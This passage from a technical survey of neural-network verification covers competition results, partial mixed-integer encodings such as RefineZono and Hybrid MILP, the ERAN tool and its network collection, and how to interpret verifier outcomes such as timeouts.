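| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner decided 94% of the instances, but almost a third of them came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Vibecheck is a new entry from Stony Brook University. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. PyRAT came third using zonotopes, so strong results are not limited to CROWN-style bounds.

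SuperSimple is a verifier that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it decided 149 of 150 instances. On 60 hard instances drawn from the six networks trained for verifiability, it found 11 counterexamples and proved no instances, while α,β-CROWN also found 11 counterexamples and proved 27 instances. The totals somewhat exaggerate the value of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of some benchmarks had removed instances that plain CROWN can prove.

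Even a highly ranked tool can fail on instances that its rivals solve. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that leading verifiers strongly complement each other. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not.

The largest network in 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Some of its 18 instances allow only one pixel to vary, which makes them far easier to verify than if every pixel could vary. The next two largest networks have 67 and 68 million parameters but only two and five inputs, respectively.

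### Whether the leaders still use mixed-integer programs

In 2021, α,β-CROWN needed Gurobi for four of the eight scored benchmarks, including the one named eran. It computed the tightest possible bounds $l$ and $u$ for as many hidden neurons as time allowed, used α-CROWN for the rest, and then began splitting.

Five years later it still uses a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks, with $l$ and $u$ from α-CROWN, and needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks. Vibecheck also includes mixed-integer solving. Bright, which came seventh, lets users send individual cases of the search to a mixed-integer solver under chosen conditions. NeuralSAT calls Gurobi only for linear programs, and PyRAT, which came third, lists no outside solver.

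## Using exact solving for part of a network

A verifier with limited time can use exact encodings for the neurons whose relaxations loosen the result most, and faster linear bounds for the rest. On small networks, α,β-CROWN solves mixed-integer programs to tighten the pre-activation bounds of selected neurons. Another approach is to write a mixed-integer program that keeps binary variables only for selected neurons.

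### How RefineZono tightens DeepZ's bounds

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, introduced RefineZono, which runs DeepZ and uses a solver to tighten its bounds along the way:

1. **Run the cheap analysis.** DeepZ bounds every neuron in the next affine layer.
2. **Tighten selected neurons.** For each selected neuron, the solver minimises and maximises the pre-activation value, subject to constraints that describe all the layers up to that point. In early layers these are mixed-integer programs. Exact programs get harder with depth, so later layers use linear programs over triangles, and the last layers may get no tightening at all.
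3. **Continue with the new bounds.** DeepZ applies its ReLU rule using the tighter $l$ and $u$. The neuron may now be stable. If not, the parallelogram around its graph is smaller.
4. **Check the property.** RefineZono tests whether the final zonotope contains a point where a rival class scores at least as high as the original one. If it doesn't, the property holds. Otherwise, RefineZono can encode the whole network as a mixed-integer program, using the bounds it has collected, which makes the method complete.

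The first affine layer needs no tightening because DeepZ's bounds are already exact there. On the small network, DeepZ puts $x_7$ in $[-1, 3]$. Solving an exact program over the two earlier ReLUs tightens this to $[0, 2]$. The tighter bounds prove that $x_7$ never exceeds 2.5 and that its ReLU is always active, neither of which follows from DeepZ's bounds.

Each program has its own time limit. If a program is stopped early, the verifier can still safely use the bound the solver has proved for all inputs, but not the best value it has found so far. For example, if time runs out at the root of the search for the largest $x_7$, the verifier must use 3, even if the solver has already found an input that gives 2. Because of the time limits, results depend on the speed of the processor, according to the documentation of ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*.

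### Which neurons get the solver's time

RefineZono first drops the neurons that DeepZ has shown are always inactive, since their output is 0 whatever their exact range. It ranks the others twice, by the width of their range, $u - l$, and by the sum of the absolute weights on their outgoing connections. It then adds the two ranks, so neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights come first.

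On the fully connected MNIST networks, RefineZono used mixed-integer programs in layers 2 to 4 and linear programs after that. In layer 2, every candidate got the full limit of one second per program. In layer 3 only the top fifth did, and in layer 4 only the top twenty-fifth. For the remaining candidates, the limit was half the average time the top group needed. In convolutional networks, RefineZono tightened only the fully connected layers, with limits of 10 or 15 seconds, because the convolutional layers had too many candidates.

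To test the ranking, Singh and colleagues reversed it on a network with nine layers of up to 200 neurons. The running time hardly changed, but RefineZono failed to verify two images that it had verified with the normal order. Every candidate still got some solver time, so the test only measures the benefit of giving the longer time limits to the right neurons. A difference of two images on one network is weak evidence that the ranking matters much.

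### What the refinement gained

The next table compares RefineZono with the two faster analyses. The percentages are out of the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images, and the times are averages per image.

| Network | Training | $\epsilon$ | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | RefineZono proved | DeepPoly time | RefineZono time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | ordinary | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% | 0.2 s | 194 s |
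| MNIST 9x100 | ordinary | 0.02 | 28% | 44% | 59% | 0.3 s | 246 s |
| MNIST 9x200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% | 0.9 s | 826 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 6.0 s | 748 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 61 s | 193 s |
| CIFAR-10 6x100 | ordinary | 0.0012 | 31% | 46% | 46% | 0.6 s | 765 s |

RefineZono proved a larger share of properties than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks in the full comparison and the same share on the other four. The gains were largest on ordinarily trained MNIST networks. On the CIFAR-10 network in the last row, RefineZono took more than 1,000 times as long as DeepPoly to reach the same result. RefineZono starts from DeepZ's bounds, which are looser than DeepPoly's, so its refinement had to make up the difference.

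Singh and colleagues expected that starting from DeepPoly would give better results. ERAN's RefinePoly starts from DeepPoly and adds joint constraints on groups of neurons. When Müller and colleagues tested it on fully connected networks, they used linear programs to tighten the bounds on neurons in every layer, but mixed-integer programs only for the second ReLU layer. They report that encoding further layers exactly did not scale on these networks.

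The number of neurons was a poor predictor of running time. ConvBig (34,688 neurons) took about a quarter as long as ConvSmall (3,604 neurons) with the same solver settings. DiffAI training had left ConvBig with few neurons to refine.

### Comparison with complete verifiers

RefineZono can also run as a complete verifier. In this mode, it applies DeepZ to the whole network and, if that fails, passes the bounds to a mixed-integer program.

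On an MNIST network with three layers and 160 neurons, Singh and colleagues compared RefineZono at $\epsilon = 0.03$ with their own implementations of two versions of Tjeng and colleagues' approach, one using bounds from interval arithmetic and the other using bounds from linear programs. Each verifier proved robustness for 85% of the images. RefineZono took 28 seconds on average, compared with 35 for the version with linear programs and 123 for the version with intervals. Its advantage over the version with linear programs is modest, and the comparison does not appear to include progressive tightening, which would have avoided solving many of those programs.

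The difference is clearer on the 9x200 network. Computing bounds for all its neurons by linear programming took more than 20 minutes per image, before any exact solving. RefineZono's entire incomplete analysis averaged 14 minutes.

Singh and colleagues also verified one ACAS Xu property known to be hard. They divided its input region into 6,300 smaller boxes and proved the property on all of them in 227 seconds. This was more than four times faster than the fastest earlier verifier for these networks, but both input splitting and exact solving contributed to this result.

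### Binary variables only in the last layers

ERAN has an option called partial MILP for convolutional networks. DeepPoly or GPUPoly first bounds every neuron. ERAN then builds a final program that represents most ReLUs with linear constraints, including constraints that cover several ReLUs jointly, and uses binary variables only in the last one or two fully connected layers. The user sets the maximum number of binary neurons and a time limit for the final program.

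ETH Zurich documents this option on CNN-B-ADV, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 neurons. At a radius of 2/255, the recommended command allows up to 250 binary neurons in one layer and 500 seconds for the final program. ERAN proves 43 of 100 correctly classified images robust, taking about 260 seconds per image on average, including runs that time out. Attacks find counterexamples for 17, so no sound verifier could prove more than 83. The remaining 40 images have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

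Müller and colleagues report that β-CROWN verified 46 of the same images in an average of 234 seconds, so the two approaches performed about equally well on this network. ERAN also used joint constraints, so its result does not show how many of the 43 proofs needed binary variables.

### Why a partial encoding is sound but incomplete

A partial encoding relaxes some neurons of the full mixed-integer program, so it still allows every computation the network can perform. If it is infeasible, there is no counterexample. (ERAN's claim to be sound under floating-point arithmetic excludes the solver, so in practice this also relies on the solver's answer being correct.)

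A feasible point proves less, because the relaxed neurons may have outputs that the network would not compute. Suppose the verifier is checking whether $x_7$ is always at most 2.5 and keeps a binary variable only for $x_5$. As in the earlier branch-and-bound search, the triangle for $x_6$ still allows $x_7 = 3$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Running the network on this input gives $x_7 = 2$, so the point is not a counterexample, but the property remains unproven.

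More time would not help, because the solver has already found the maximum of this program, 3. A complete verifier could split the other neuron, but the partial encoding has no binary variable for it. In principle, the verifier can recover completeness by adding binary variables for more neurons until none is relaxed, which restores the full mixed-integer program.

The position of the binary neurons also matters. If only the ReLU on $x_8$ in the last hidden layer were binary, the bound on $x_7$ would still be 3, because both loose triangles are in the layer before it. Exact encodings in the last layers cannot undo errors from earlier layers, though they may prevent new errors.

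### Scoring neurons from a relaxed solution

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) combines partial encodings with layer-by-layer tightening. From the second hidden layer onwards, the method solves small mixed-integer programs to find each neuron's lower and upper limits. For each target neuron, it selects a few earlier neurons to keep binary and relaxes all the others. The programs for the next layer use the resulting limits. Programs for neurons in the same layer can run in parallel.

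With $K$ binary neurons, a program has at most $2^K$ cases, no matter how many neurons are unstable. This keeps each program manageable but makes the choice of the $K$ neurons crucial.

To choose them, the method first solves the linear program in which all neurons are relaxed. Suppose the target is $z$ and the goal is its upper limit. In the linear program's solution, neuron $b$ in the preceding layer has the pre-activation value $x_b^*$ and the output $y_b^*$. If $w_b$ is the weight from $b$ to $z$, its score is

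$$s_b = w_b\,\bigl(y_b^* - \max(0, x_b^*)\bigr).$$

The bracketed term is how much the relaxation overstates the neuron's output at this solution, and multiplying it by the weight gives the effect on $z$.

For a neuron two layers back, the method replaces the relaxed output with the correct one and passes the change forward. To pass it through a neuron in between, the method uses the upper line of that neuron's triangle if its weight to $z$ is positive, and the ReLU itself if the weight is negative. The earlier neuron's score is the resulting drop in $z$.

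An earlier method scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its weight by the width of its range, which can select neurons that do not matter. For example, in the upper limit on $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$, the weight on $x_6$ is negative, so the linear program already sets $x_6$ to its lowest allowed value, which lies on the ReLU's graph. The new score is therefore 0, but the earlier method gives $x_6$ a positive score because its range is wide.

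Liao and colleagues prove that the score is never less than the improvement from making that one neuron binary. A score of 0 therefore means that making only this neuron binary would not help, though it can still matter in combination with others. For example, one solution of the linear program for the maximum of $x_7$ lies at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, with $x_5 = 2$ and $x_6 = 1$, where the scores are 0 for $x_5$ and 1 for $x_6$. Making only $x_6$ binary leaves the bound at 3, because another input also reaches 3. The bound falls to 2 only when $x_5$ is binary too.

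The score still worked well in experiments. On one image for CNN-B-ADV, 10 binary neurons chosen by this score gave bounds as tight as 22 chosen by a score adapted from branch and bound, and 4 gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by weight and width. Results were similar on a second image.

### How many neurons stay binary

Liao and colleagues measured the effect of $K$ on the average width of the ranges in the third layer of an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, using one image:

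| Binary neurons | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 s |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 s |
| 21 | 1.13 | 47.6 s |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373 s |
| 116 (all) | 0.90 | 3,300 s |

With 21 binary neurons, the method achieved almost three-quarters of the possible reduction in about 1.4% of the time that the full encoding took.

For the main experiments on fully connected networks, Liao and colleagues used 48 binary neurons per program for the second hidden layer, 21 to 24 for the third, 11 to 14 for the fourth and fewer for each later layer. Programs for the output scores had 14 to 17. They added the last three neurons in each range only if those neurons' scores exceeded 0.01. On CNN-B-ADV, they used 200 binary neurons for the second layer and 45 to 300 for the output.

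Using binary variables for only a few neurons was also faster than using them for every neuron and stopping the solver early. In another test on the 500-ReLU network, encoding six neurons this way gave an average width of 2.80 in 21 seconds. Encoding every neuron this way, with a time limit on each program, took 407 seconds to reach the same width.

### Results against α,β-CROWN

The complete verifier, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 on larger networks, and then applies the partial programs to the images still undecided. Liao and colleagues tested it on five ordinarily trained MNIST networks from the ERAN collection, on CNN-B-ADV, and on a residual network trained to be easy to verify. They used the first 100 test images for each network.

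The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image. The α,β-CROWN column uses a limit of 2,000 seconds. Refined β-CROWN is the version that first tightens the bounds on hidden neurons with full mixed-integer programs. For the last two verifiers, the count is the number of images that survived the attack minus the number left undecided.

| Network | $\epsilon$ | Attack failed | α,β-CROWN | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
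|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 0.026 | 90 | 40 (1,026 s) | 77 (92 s) | 77 (46 s) |
| MNIST 6x200 | 0.015 | 96 | 50 (930 s) | 87 (80 s) | 88 (71 s) |
| MNIST 9x100 | 0.026 | 86 | 28 (1,163 s) | 65 (102 s) | 71 (61 s) |
| MNIST 9x200 | 0.015 | 91 | 37 (1,083 s) | 75 (83 s) | 83 (78 s) |
| MNIST 6x500 | 0.035 | 94 | 44 (1,002 s) | not run | 84 (402 s) |
| CNN-B-ADV | 2/255 | 62 | 42 (373 s) | not run | 51 (417 s) |
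| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 25 | 25 (2 s) | not run | 25 (2 s) |

(For 9x100, another table in the paper prints 930 seconds for α,β-CROWN. The 1,163 seconds fit better, because 58 undecided images at 2,000 seconds each already average 1,160 over the 100 images.)

On the first six networks, Hybrid MILP verified 9 to 46 more images than α,β-CROWN. Raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds let it verify only two to seven more images on each MNIST network. A full mixed-integer encoding did no better on 6x100, verifying 40 images with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

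The comparison holds the networks, images and radii fixed. Hybrid MILP also starts with α,β-CROWN, so its additional proofs over the short run come from the partial programs. But several other differences affect how far the results support partial encodings in particular:

- **Exact solving in the baseline.** Plain α,β-CROWN did not use mixed-integer tightening in these runs. Refined β-CROWN did, and Hybrid MILP's lead over it is only 0, 1, 6 and 8 images on the four networks where both ran. Most of the improvement over α,β-CROWN on these networks therefore comes from using exact programs at all, and less of it from choosing the binary neurons well. Liao and colleagues report that Refined β-CROWN could not handle the two larger hard networks, where partial encodings have a clearer advantage.
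- **Hardware.** The partial programs ran on 20 processor threads, while α,β-CROWN did most of its work on graphics processors. Equal running times do not mean equal amounts of computation.
- **Tuning.** Liao and colleagues chose the numbers of binary neurons experimentally, partly to match Refined β-CROWN's running time. They reused α,β-CROWN's published settings and changed only the time limit.
- **Selection.** They chose the six hard networks to show where branch and bound struggles. On the residual network, α,β-CROWN had already proved every image that survived the attack.

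They also state that other methods are more than ten times slower than partial encodings on hard instances. Their table does not support this for the small networks, where Refined β-CROWN took at most twice as long.

The 51 images proved robust on CNN-B-ADV are not directly comparable with ERAN's 43 because the two tests used different sets of images. ERAN's test used 100 images that the network classified correctly, and 83 of them survived the attack. The network classified only 78 of Liao and colleagues' images correctly, and 62 of those survived.

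### The 6x500 network and MNIST image 3

Liao and colleagues describe one hard case in an appendix to show what partial encodings can achieve. They report that their method verified $\epsilon = 1.054$ for MNIST image 3 on the 6x500 network, while α,β-CROWN reached 0.0467 within 10,000 seconds.

The first number, a radius of 1.054, cannot be right. The same passage places the nearest known counterexample at a radius of about 0.11, so a box of radius 1.054 contains it and no sound verifier could prove robustness there. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that box would also contain every possible image, and a proof would mean that the network assigns them all to the same class.

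The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. A radius of 0.1054 would be just below that of the counterexample and about 2.3 times the radius α,β-CROWN proved. The accompanying table is consistent with this but does not confirm it, because it gives solver times for this image only at 0.035 and 0.1. The average time per program rose from 1.4 seconds at the smaller radius to 44.6 seconds at the larger, and the slowest program took 310 seconds.

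## The ERAN tool, its networks and the competition category

The 6x500 network comes from a collection that ETH Zurich publishes with ERAN, its Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks. The name ERAN refers to the analyser, the collection of trained networks, and a benchmark called eran in the 2021 verification competition. Despite the shared name, one of the two networks in the benchmark does not match any network in the collection.

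### The analyses inside the tool

ERAN contains several of the methods from earlier sections. The user picks one with a setting called the domain. A separate setting, called complete, is off by default. ETH Zurich's *ERAN* documents the following options:

| Analysis | What it computes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | zonotopes | fast, incomplete |
| DeepPoly | linear bounds with back-substitution | fast, incomplete |
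| GPUPoly | DeepPoly's bounds on a graphics processor | fast, incomplete |
| RefineZono | DeepZ, tightened by linear and mixed-integer programs | slower, incomplete |
| RefinePoly, RefineGPUPoly | DeepPoly or GPUPoly with PRIMA's joint constraints, optionally tightened by solvers | slower, incomplete |
| DeepZ or DeepPoly with "complete" switched on | a mixed-integer program that uses the analysis's bounds | complete |

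The last row is complete only for piecewise-linear networks, so on a sigmoid network every ERAN analysis is incomplete.

Saying that a method "beats ERAN" therefore means little without naming the ERAN analysis it was compared with. For example, on the MNIST 6x100 network, PRIMA (which ERAN runs through RefinePoly) proved more than three times as many images robust as plain DeepPoly.

A researcher who runs ERAN with its default time limits may get a weaker baseline than the published results. The default in RefineZono and RefinePoly is one second for each linear or mixed-integer program, but ETH Zurich recommends ten seconds for fully connected networks and up to 250 seconds for the final mixed-integer program on convolutional networks.

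ERAN is also slower than some rivals because it guards against rounding errors. According to Bak and colleagues, it computes in 64-bit precision, which is up to 16 times slower than 32-bit on some graphics processors. Its rounding-safe arithmetic also performs four times as many operations. Together, these can make a calculation up to 64 times slower than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

### "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" and "Failed"

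ERAN first checks that the network classifies the image correctly and prints an error message if it does not. For the remaining images, it prints one of three verdicts:

- **"Verified safe"** means that ERAN has proved robustness on the whole region.
- **"Verified unsafe"** means that ERAN has found a concrete counterexample. It prints the image with the correct label and the wrong one.
- **"Failed"** means that ERAN has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

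"Failed" means that the analysis could not prove the property, not that the network violates it. For example, if ERAN checked whether $x_7$ in the small network is always at most 2.5, it would return "Failed" with DeepPoly alone and "Verified safe" with the complete option.

ERAN searches for a counterexample whenever a proof attempt fails, whether or not the complete option is on, so an incomplete analysis can also end in "Verified unsafe".

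The three verdicts do not distinguish an analysis that finished without an answer from one that ran out of time, so a user who sees "Failed" has to check the settings and running time to judge whether a longer run might help.

After the last image, ERAN prints the fraction of correctly classified images that it proved robust. This is a lower bound on the network's robustness, because every "Failed" image is counted as not robust, even if the network is robust on it.

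### Whether ERAN is still maintained

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains ERAN. In April 2024, its installation instructions required Gurobi 9.1.2, Python 3.6 or later and TensorFlow 1.11 or later. The group had moved on to MN-BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier that uses PRIMA's constraints and came second in the 2022 competition. Liao and colleagues describe MN-BaB as built on ERAN and PRIMA.

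Researchers still use ERAN as a baseline. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues included it for CPU-only runs in their 2026 evaluation of Scepter. Scepter ran DeepZ 522 times as fast as ERAN did, an even larger speedup than for DeepPoly.

### The network collection

ETH Zurich lists 66 image classifiers, 33 for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10. They range from 110 units to about 967,000:

| Architecture | Units, MNIST | Units, CIFAR-10 | Activation | Training |
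|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, layers of 50 to 200 | 110 to 1,610 | 410 to 1,810 | ReLU | ordinary (one MNIST network: DiffAI) |
| Fully connected, 6x500 | 3,000 | 3,000 | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | ordinary, PGD at two radii |
| Fully connected, layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 6,144 | ReLU | ordinary |
| ConvSmall | 3,604 | 4,852 | ReLU | ordinary, PGD, DiffAI |
| ConvMed | 5,704 | 7,144 | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | ordinary, PGD at two radii |
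| ConvMaxpool | 13,798 | 53,938 | ReLU with max-pooling | ordinary |
| ConvBig | 48,064 | 62,464 | ReLU | DiffAI |
| ConvSuper | 88,544 | none | ReLU | DiffAI |
| Skip | 71,650 | none | ReLU | DiffAI |
| ResNetTiny | none | 311,000 | ReLU | PGD, DiffAI |
| ResNet18 | none | 558,000 | ReLU | PGD, DiffAI |
| SkipNet18 | none | 558,000 | ReLU | DiffAI |
| ResNet34 | none | 967,000 | ReLU | DiffAI |

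For 6x500 and ConvMed, the two PGD training radii were 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 0.0078 and 0.0313 (about 2/255 and 8/255) on CIFAR-10. Each architecture comes in nine versions, covering every combination of three activation functions and three kinds of training, so a researcher can change the activation function or the training while keeping the other fixed.

The collection also contains the first 100 test images of each dataset, the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and the properties to check on them. It does not fix a perturbation radius for each image classifier. Later papers mostly adopted the radii from the kPoly and PRIMA evaluations, such as 0.026 for 6x100 and 0.015 for 9x200.

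Some networks that often appear alongside the collection came from elsewhere. CNN-B-ADV, for example, was introduced to test a verifier based on semidefinite programming. ETH Zurich uses it to demonstrate the partial mixed-integer encoding, but it is not on the list of 66.

### Why "9x200" has eight hidden layers

The fully connected networks are not named consistently. On MNIST, 9x200 has 1,610 listed units, which is eight hidden layers of 200 plus ten outputs. The CIFAR-10 network with the same name has 1,810, which is nine hidden layers plus the outputs. The 6x500 network has six hidden layers, because its 3,000 units are exactly six layers of 500, with the outputs not counted.

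| Name in the collection | Dataset | Listed units | Hidden layers | Name in Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x100 | MNIST | 510 | 5 | 5×100 |
| 9x100 | MNIST | 810 | 8 | 8×100 |
| 6x200 | MNIST | 1,010 | 5 | 5×200 |
| 9x200 | MNIST | 1,610 | 8 | 8×200 |
| 6x500 | MNIST | 3,000 | 6 | 6×500 |
| 6x100 | CIFAR-10 | 610 | 6 | not used |
| 9x200 | CIFAR-10 | 1,810 | 9 | not used |

The layer counts in the first four names probably include the output layer. ETH Zurich lists six activation layers for the MNIST 6x100 network, one more than it has hidden layers, which suggests that a ReLU also follows the ten outputs.

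Renaming the networks by their hidden layers creates a new ambiguity, because ETH Zurich's list already contains an MNIST network called 5x100. That network also has 510 units, but it was trained with DiffAI. The 5×100 network of Liao and colleagues had ordinary training and is listed as 6x100. Anyone who downloads the file named 5x100 to reproduce their results would test a different network that is probably much easier to verify.

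Published sizes disagree as well. The 2019 DeepPoly paper gives 610 neurons for the MNIST network in its first experiment, but ETH Zurich's account of what appears to be the same experiment identifies the network as 6x100, which has 510 units. The MNIST ConvBig network has 48,064 units in the list and 34,688 neurons in the 2019 paper, while an example command in ERAN's documentation gives up to 35,000. To be sure that two papers used the same network, a reader should compare not only the name and size but also the number of correctly classified images and the share that survive an attack.

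### Why the collection became a common yardstick

The files are public, they come with published results, and the images are easy to reproduce because they are the first in each test set. ETH Zurich also asks researchers who want to compare with AI2, its earlier analyser, to use ERAN instead. Once kPoly, OptC2V, PRIMA and β-CROWN had reported results on the same networks, images and radii, researchers could compare a new method with all of them by running it on a few files.

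The small MNIST networks are also hard enough to show differences between verifiers. On 6x100, PRIMA verified only 61% of the images on which the attacks had failed. On the ordinarily trained ConvSmall, which has seven times as many units, it verified 598 of 746 such images, or 80%, at a radius of 0.12. On a residual network trained to be verifiable, it verified 249 of 253, or 98%. If every verifier scored that high, it would be hard to tell which was better.

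The collection is less suited to showing how verifiers would perform on networks that people use. Its image classifiers cover only two datasets, both of small pictures. It has no language models or transformers, and its only application outside image classification is ACAS Xu. The sigmoid and tanh networks are all versions of two architectures, 6x500 and ConvMed.

Network size is also correlated with training method. Of the nine networks with more than 60,000 units, seven were trained with DiffAI and two with PGD. The two largest ordinarily trained networks have 53,938 and 13,798 units. A verifier's success on the largest ERAN networks may therefore be due to how those networks were trained.

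A hundred images is also a small sample. If a verifier proves robustness on half of them, the standard error of that share is about five percentage points, so the result is only a rough estimate of the network's robustness. The results are more informative for comparing two verifiers, because both are tested on the same images. But a lead of one or two images could easily disappear on another hundred.

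### The eran category of the 2021 competition

ETH Zurich's team proposed the eran category to study how the choice of activation function affects verification. Bak and colleagues describe its two networks, both with ordinary training on MNIST:

| | ReLU network | Sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 8 of 200 neurons | 6 of 200 neurons |
| Perturbation radius | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Images | 36 | 36 |
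| Time limit per image | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The team drew random test images until it had 36 correctly classified ones for each network. At five minutes each, the 72 images add up to six hours, the most the rules allowed for one benchmark.

The ReLU network appears to be the collection's 9x200, since the number and width of its layers, its training and its usual radius all match. The sigmoid network doesn't match any network in the list, because the fully connected sigmoid networks there all have layers of 500 neurons.

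Bak and colleagues' overview of the benchmarks gives the size of the largest ERAN network as 1.68M. This is a file size, not a number of parameters. A network with 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of 200 neurons and ten outputs has 440,410 weights and biases, which take up 1.68 mebibytes at four bytes each.

Seven tools entered the category. The last column counts the images for which a tool got no credited answer:

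| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Settled, of 72 | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 60 | 1 | 61 | 11 |
| VeriNet | 48 | 1 | 49 | 23 |
| Debona | 47 | 2 | 49 | 23 |
| ERAN | 46 | 1 | 47 | 25 |
| OVAL | 21 | 0 | 21 | 51 |
| Marabou | 19 | 0 | 19 | 53 |
| NNV | 10 | 0 | 10 | 62 |

ERAN finished third on points in the category named after it, ahead of Debona. Debona lost points for answers that conflicted with those of other tools. ERAN was never the fastest tool on an image. It ran on the CPU in this category, as it did on ACAS Xu.

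ERAN may have stopped before the time limit on some of the 25 images it left open. In incomplete mode, its team first ran a PGD attack and then a series of increasingly precise analyses that was the same for every image in a benchmark. If the last analysis failed, ERAN could stop early, even though a slower one might have succeeded.

Almost every image in the category tests a tool's ability to find proofs. No tool found more than two counterexamples, which fits the earlier experiments on 9x200, where attacks rarely succeeded at the same radius. By contrast, the winner on the marabou-cifar10 benchmark found 52 counterexamples and only one proof.

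### How much of the difference comes from sigmoid

The category totals combine both networks, although not every tool supported both. OVAL supported ReLU and pooling layers but not sigmoid, so all 21 of its proofs must be for the ReLU network, where they cover 58% of that network's images. The 51 images it left unsettled include all 36 from the sigmoid network. Marabou's team did not list sigmoid among the tool's supported functions either, so its 19 proofs are probably also for the ReLU network.

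Among the leading tools, α,β-CROWN settled 61 images in total. Neither network has more than 36 images, so it must have settled at least 25 on each. By the same reasoning, VeriNet settled at least 13 on each network and ERAN at least 11. The exact split can be computed from the result files in VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, which list the network, property, verdict and time for each run.

Wang and colleagues found that β-CROWN proved 77% of the images on 9x200 at the same radius. At that rate, α,β-CROWN would have proved about 28 of the 36 ReLU images, which would leave 33 of the 36 sigmoid images. This estimate is rough because 36 images is a small sample and the time limits and hardware were different.

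The sigmoid network has two fewer hidden layers and is tested at a smaller radius, both of which make verification easier. Even with an exact split, if tools proved more on the sigmoid network, the activation function would be only one of several possible reasons.

### ERAN on the ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each. ETH Zurich reports that complete verification with ERAN took an average of 15.5, 11.4, 1.9 and 1.1 seconds for the first four properties. The other six took between 2.1 seconds (property 10) and 111 seconds (property 8). These times imply that ERAN needed about 26 minutes for the whole benchmark.

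In the 2021 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, ERAN settled 171 of 186 instances, proving 125 properties and finding 46 counterexamples. Four tools (nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN) each settled 185, with 13 more proofs than ERAN and one more counterexample.

The averages in ETH Zurich's documentation are all below the competition's limit, but they can hide individual instances that take much longer. One example is property 2 on the network numbered 4-2, for which VNN-COMP publishes the results of every tool. ERAN timed out, although its documented average for property 2 is 11.4 seconds. nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds, Venus in 10.5, VeriNet in 41.1, OVAL in 62.5 and α,β-CROWN in 64.8. (ERAN's documented times also come from a different computer, so part of the discrepancy may be due to hardware.)

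### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The small MNIST networks are still useful as hard cases. Liao and colleagues used five of them in 2025, partly because they consider VNN-COMP's benchmarks too easy. They write that for five years the competition has concentrated on instances that tools can solve within tens of seconds, and that developers have tuned their verifiers for such instances.

The results on 6x100 support the claim that harder cases remain. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, Marabou 2.0 proved 28 of the first 100 images robust, taking 6,200 seconds on average, and nnenum proved 49, taking 4,995 seconds on average. Even the partial mixed-integer programs left 13 images undecided, though the network has only 500 hidden neurons.

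Researchers also use the collection to test speed and scale. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues drew their 44 networks from the ERAN collection, the competition's benchmarks and a library of robust image classifiers. Their ResNet18 and ResNet34 are the same sizes as their namesakes in the ERAN collection. Only Scepter completed DeepPoly on ResNet50 and VGG-16, which are 3 and 14 times as large as the largest ERAN network. The ERAN collection therefore no longer includes the largest networks DeepPoly can process, but researchers can still use it to compare how much two verifiers prove on small, difficult networks.

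## How to read timeouts, infeasible results and other outcomes

Comparisons between verifiers usually report the number of images on which each one proved the network robust, and count the rest as failures. A failure is evidence against the network only if the verifier found a counterexample, rather than timing out, crashing or failing to load the network.

### What each outcome shows

The table assumes that the constraints describe a counterexample, as in the earlier encodings, and that the bounds and the software are correct.

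| Outcome | What it shows about the network |
|---|---|
| Infeasible | The property holds. This is true for exact and relaxed encodings. |
| Feasible point, exact encoding | The property fails, once running the network on that input confirms the violation. |
| Feasible point, relaxed encoding | Nothing, unless running the network on that input happens to give a violation. |
| Positive lower bound on the margin at the time limit | The property holds, even though the solver never found the exact minimum. |
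| Time limit with neither a usable bound nor a counterexample | Nothing. A longer run might settle the question. |
| Out of memory | Nothing. More time on the same machine with the same settings would not help. |
| Numerical error | Nothing. Any bounds from before the error need checking. |
| Unsupported layer | Nothing. The tool never analysed the network. |
| Incomplete analysis failed | Nothing. The bounds were too loose, and repeating the same analysis would give the same result. |

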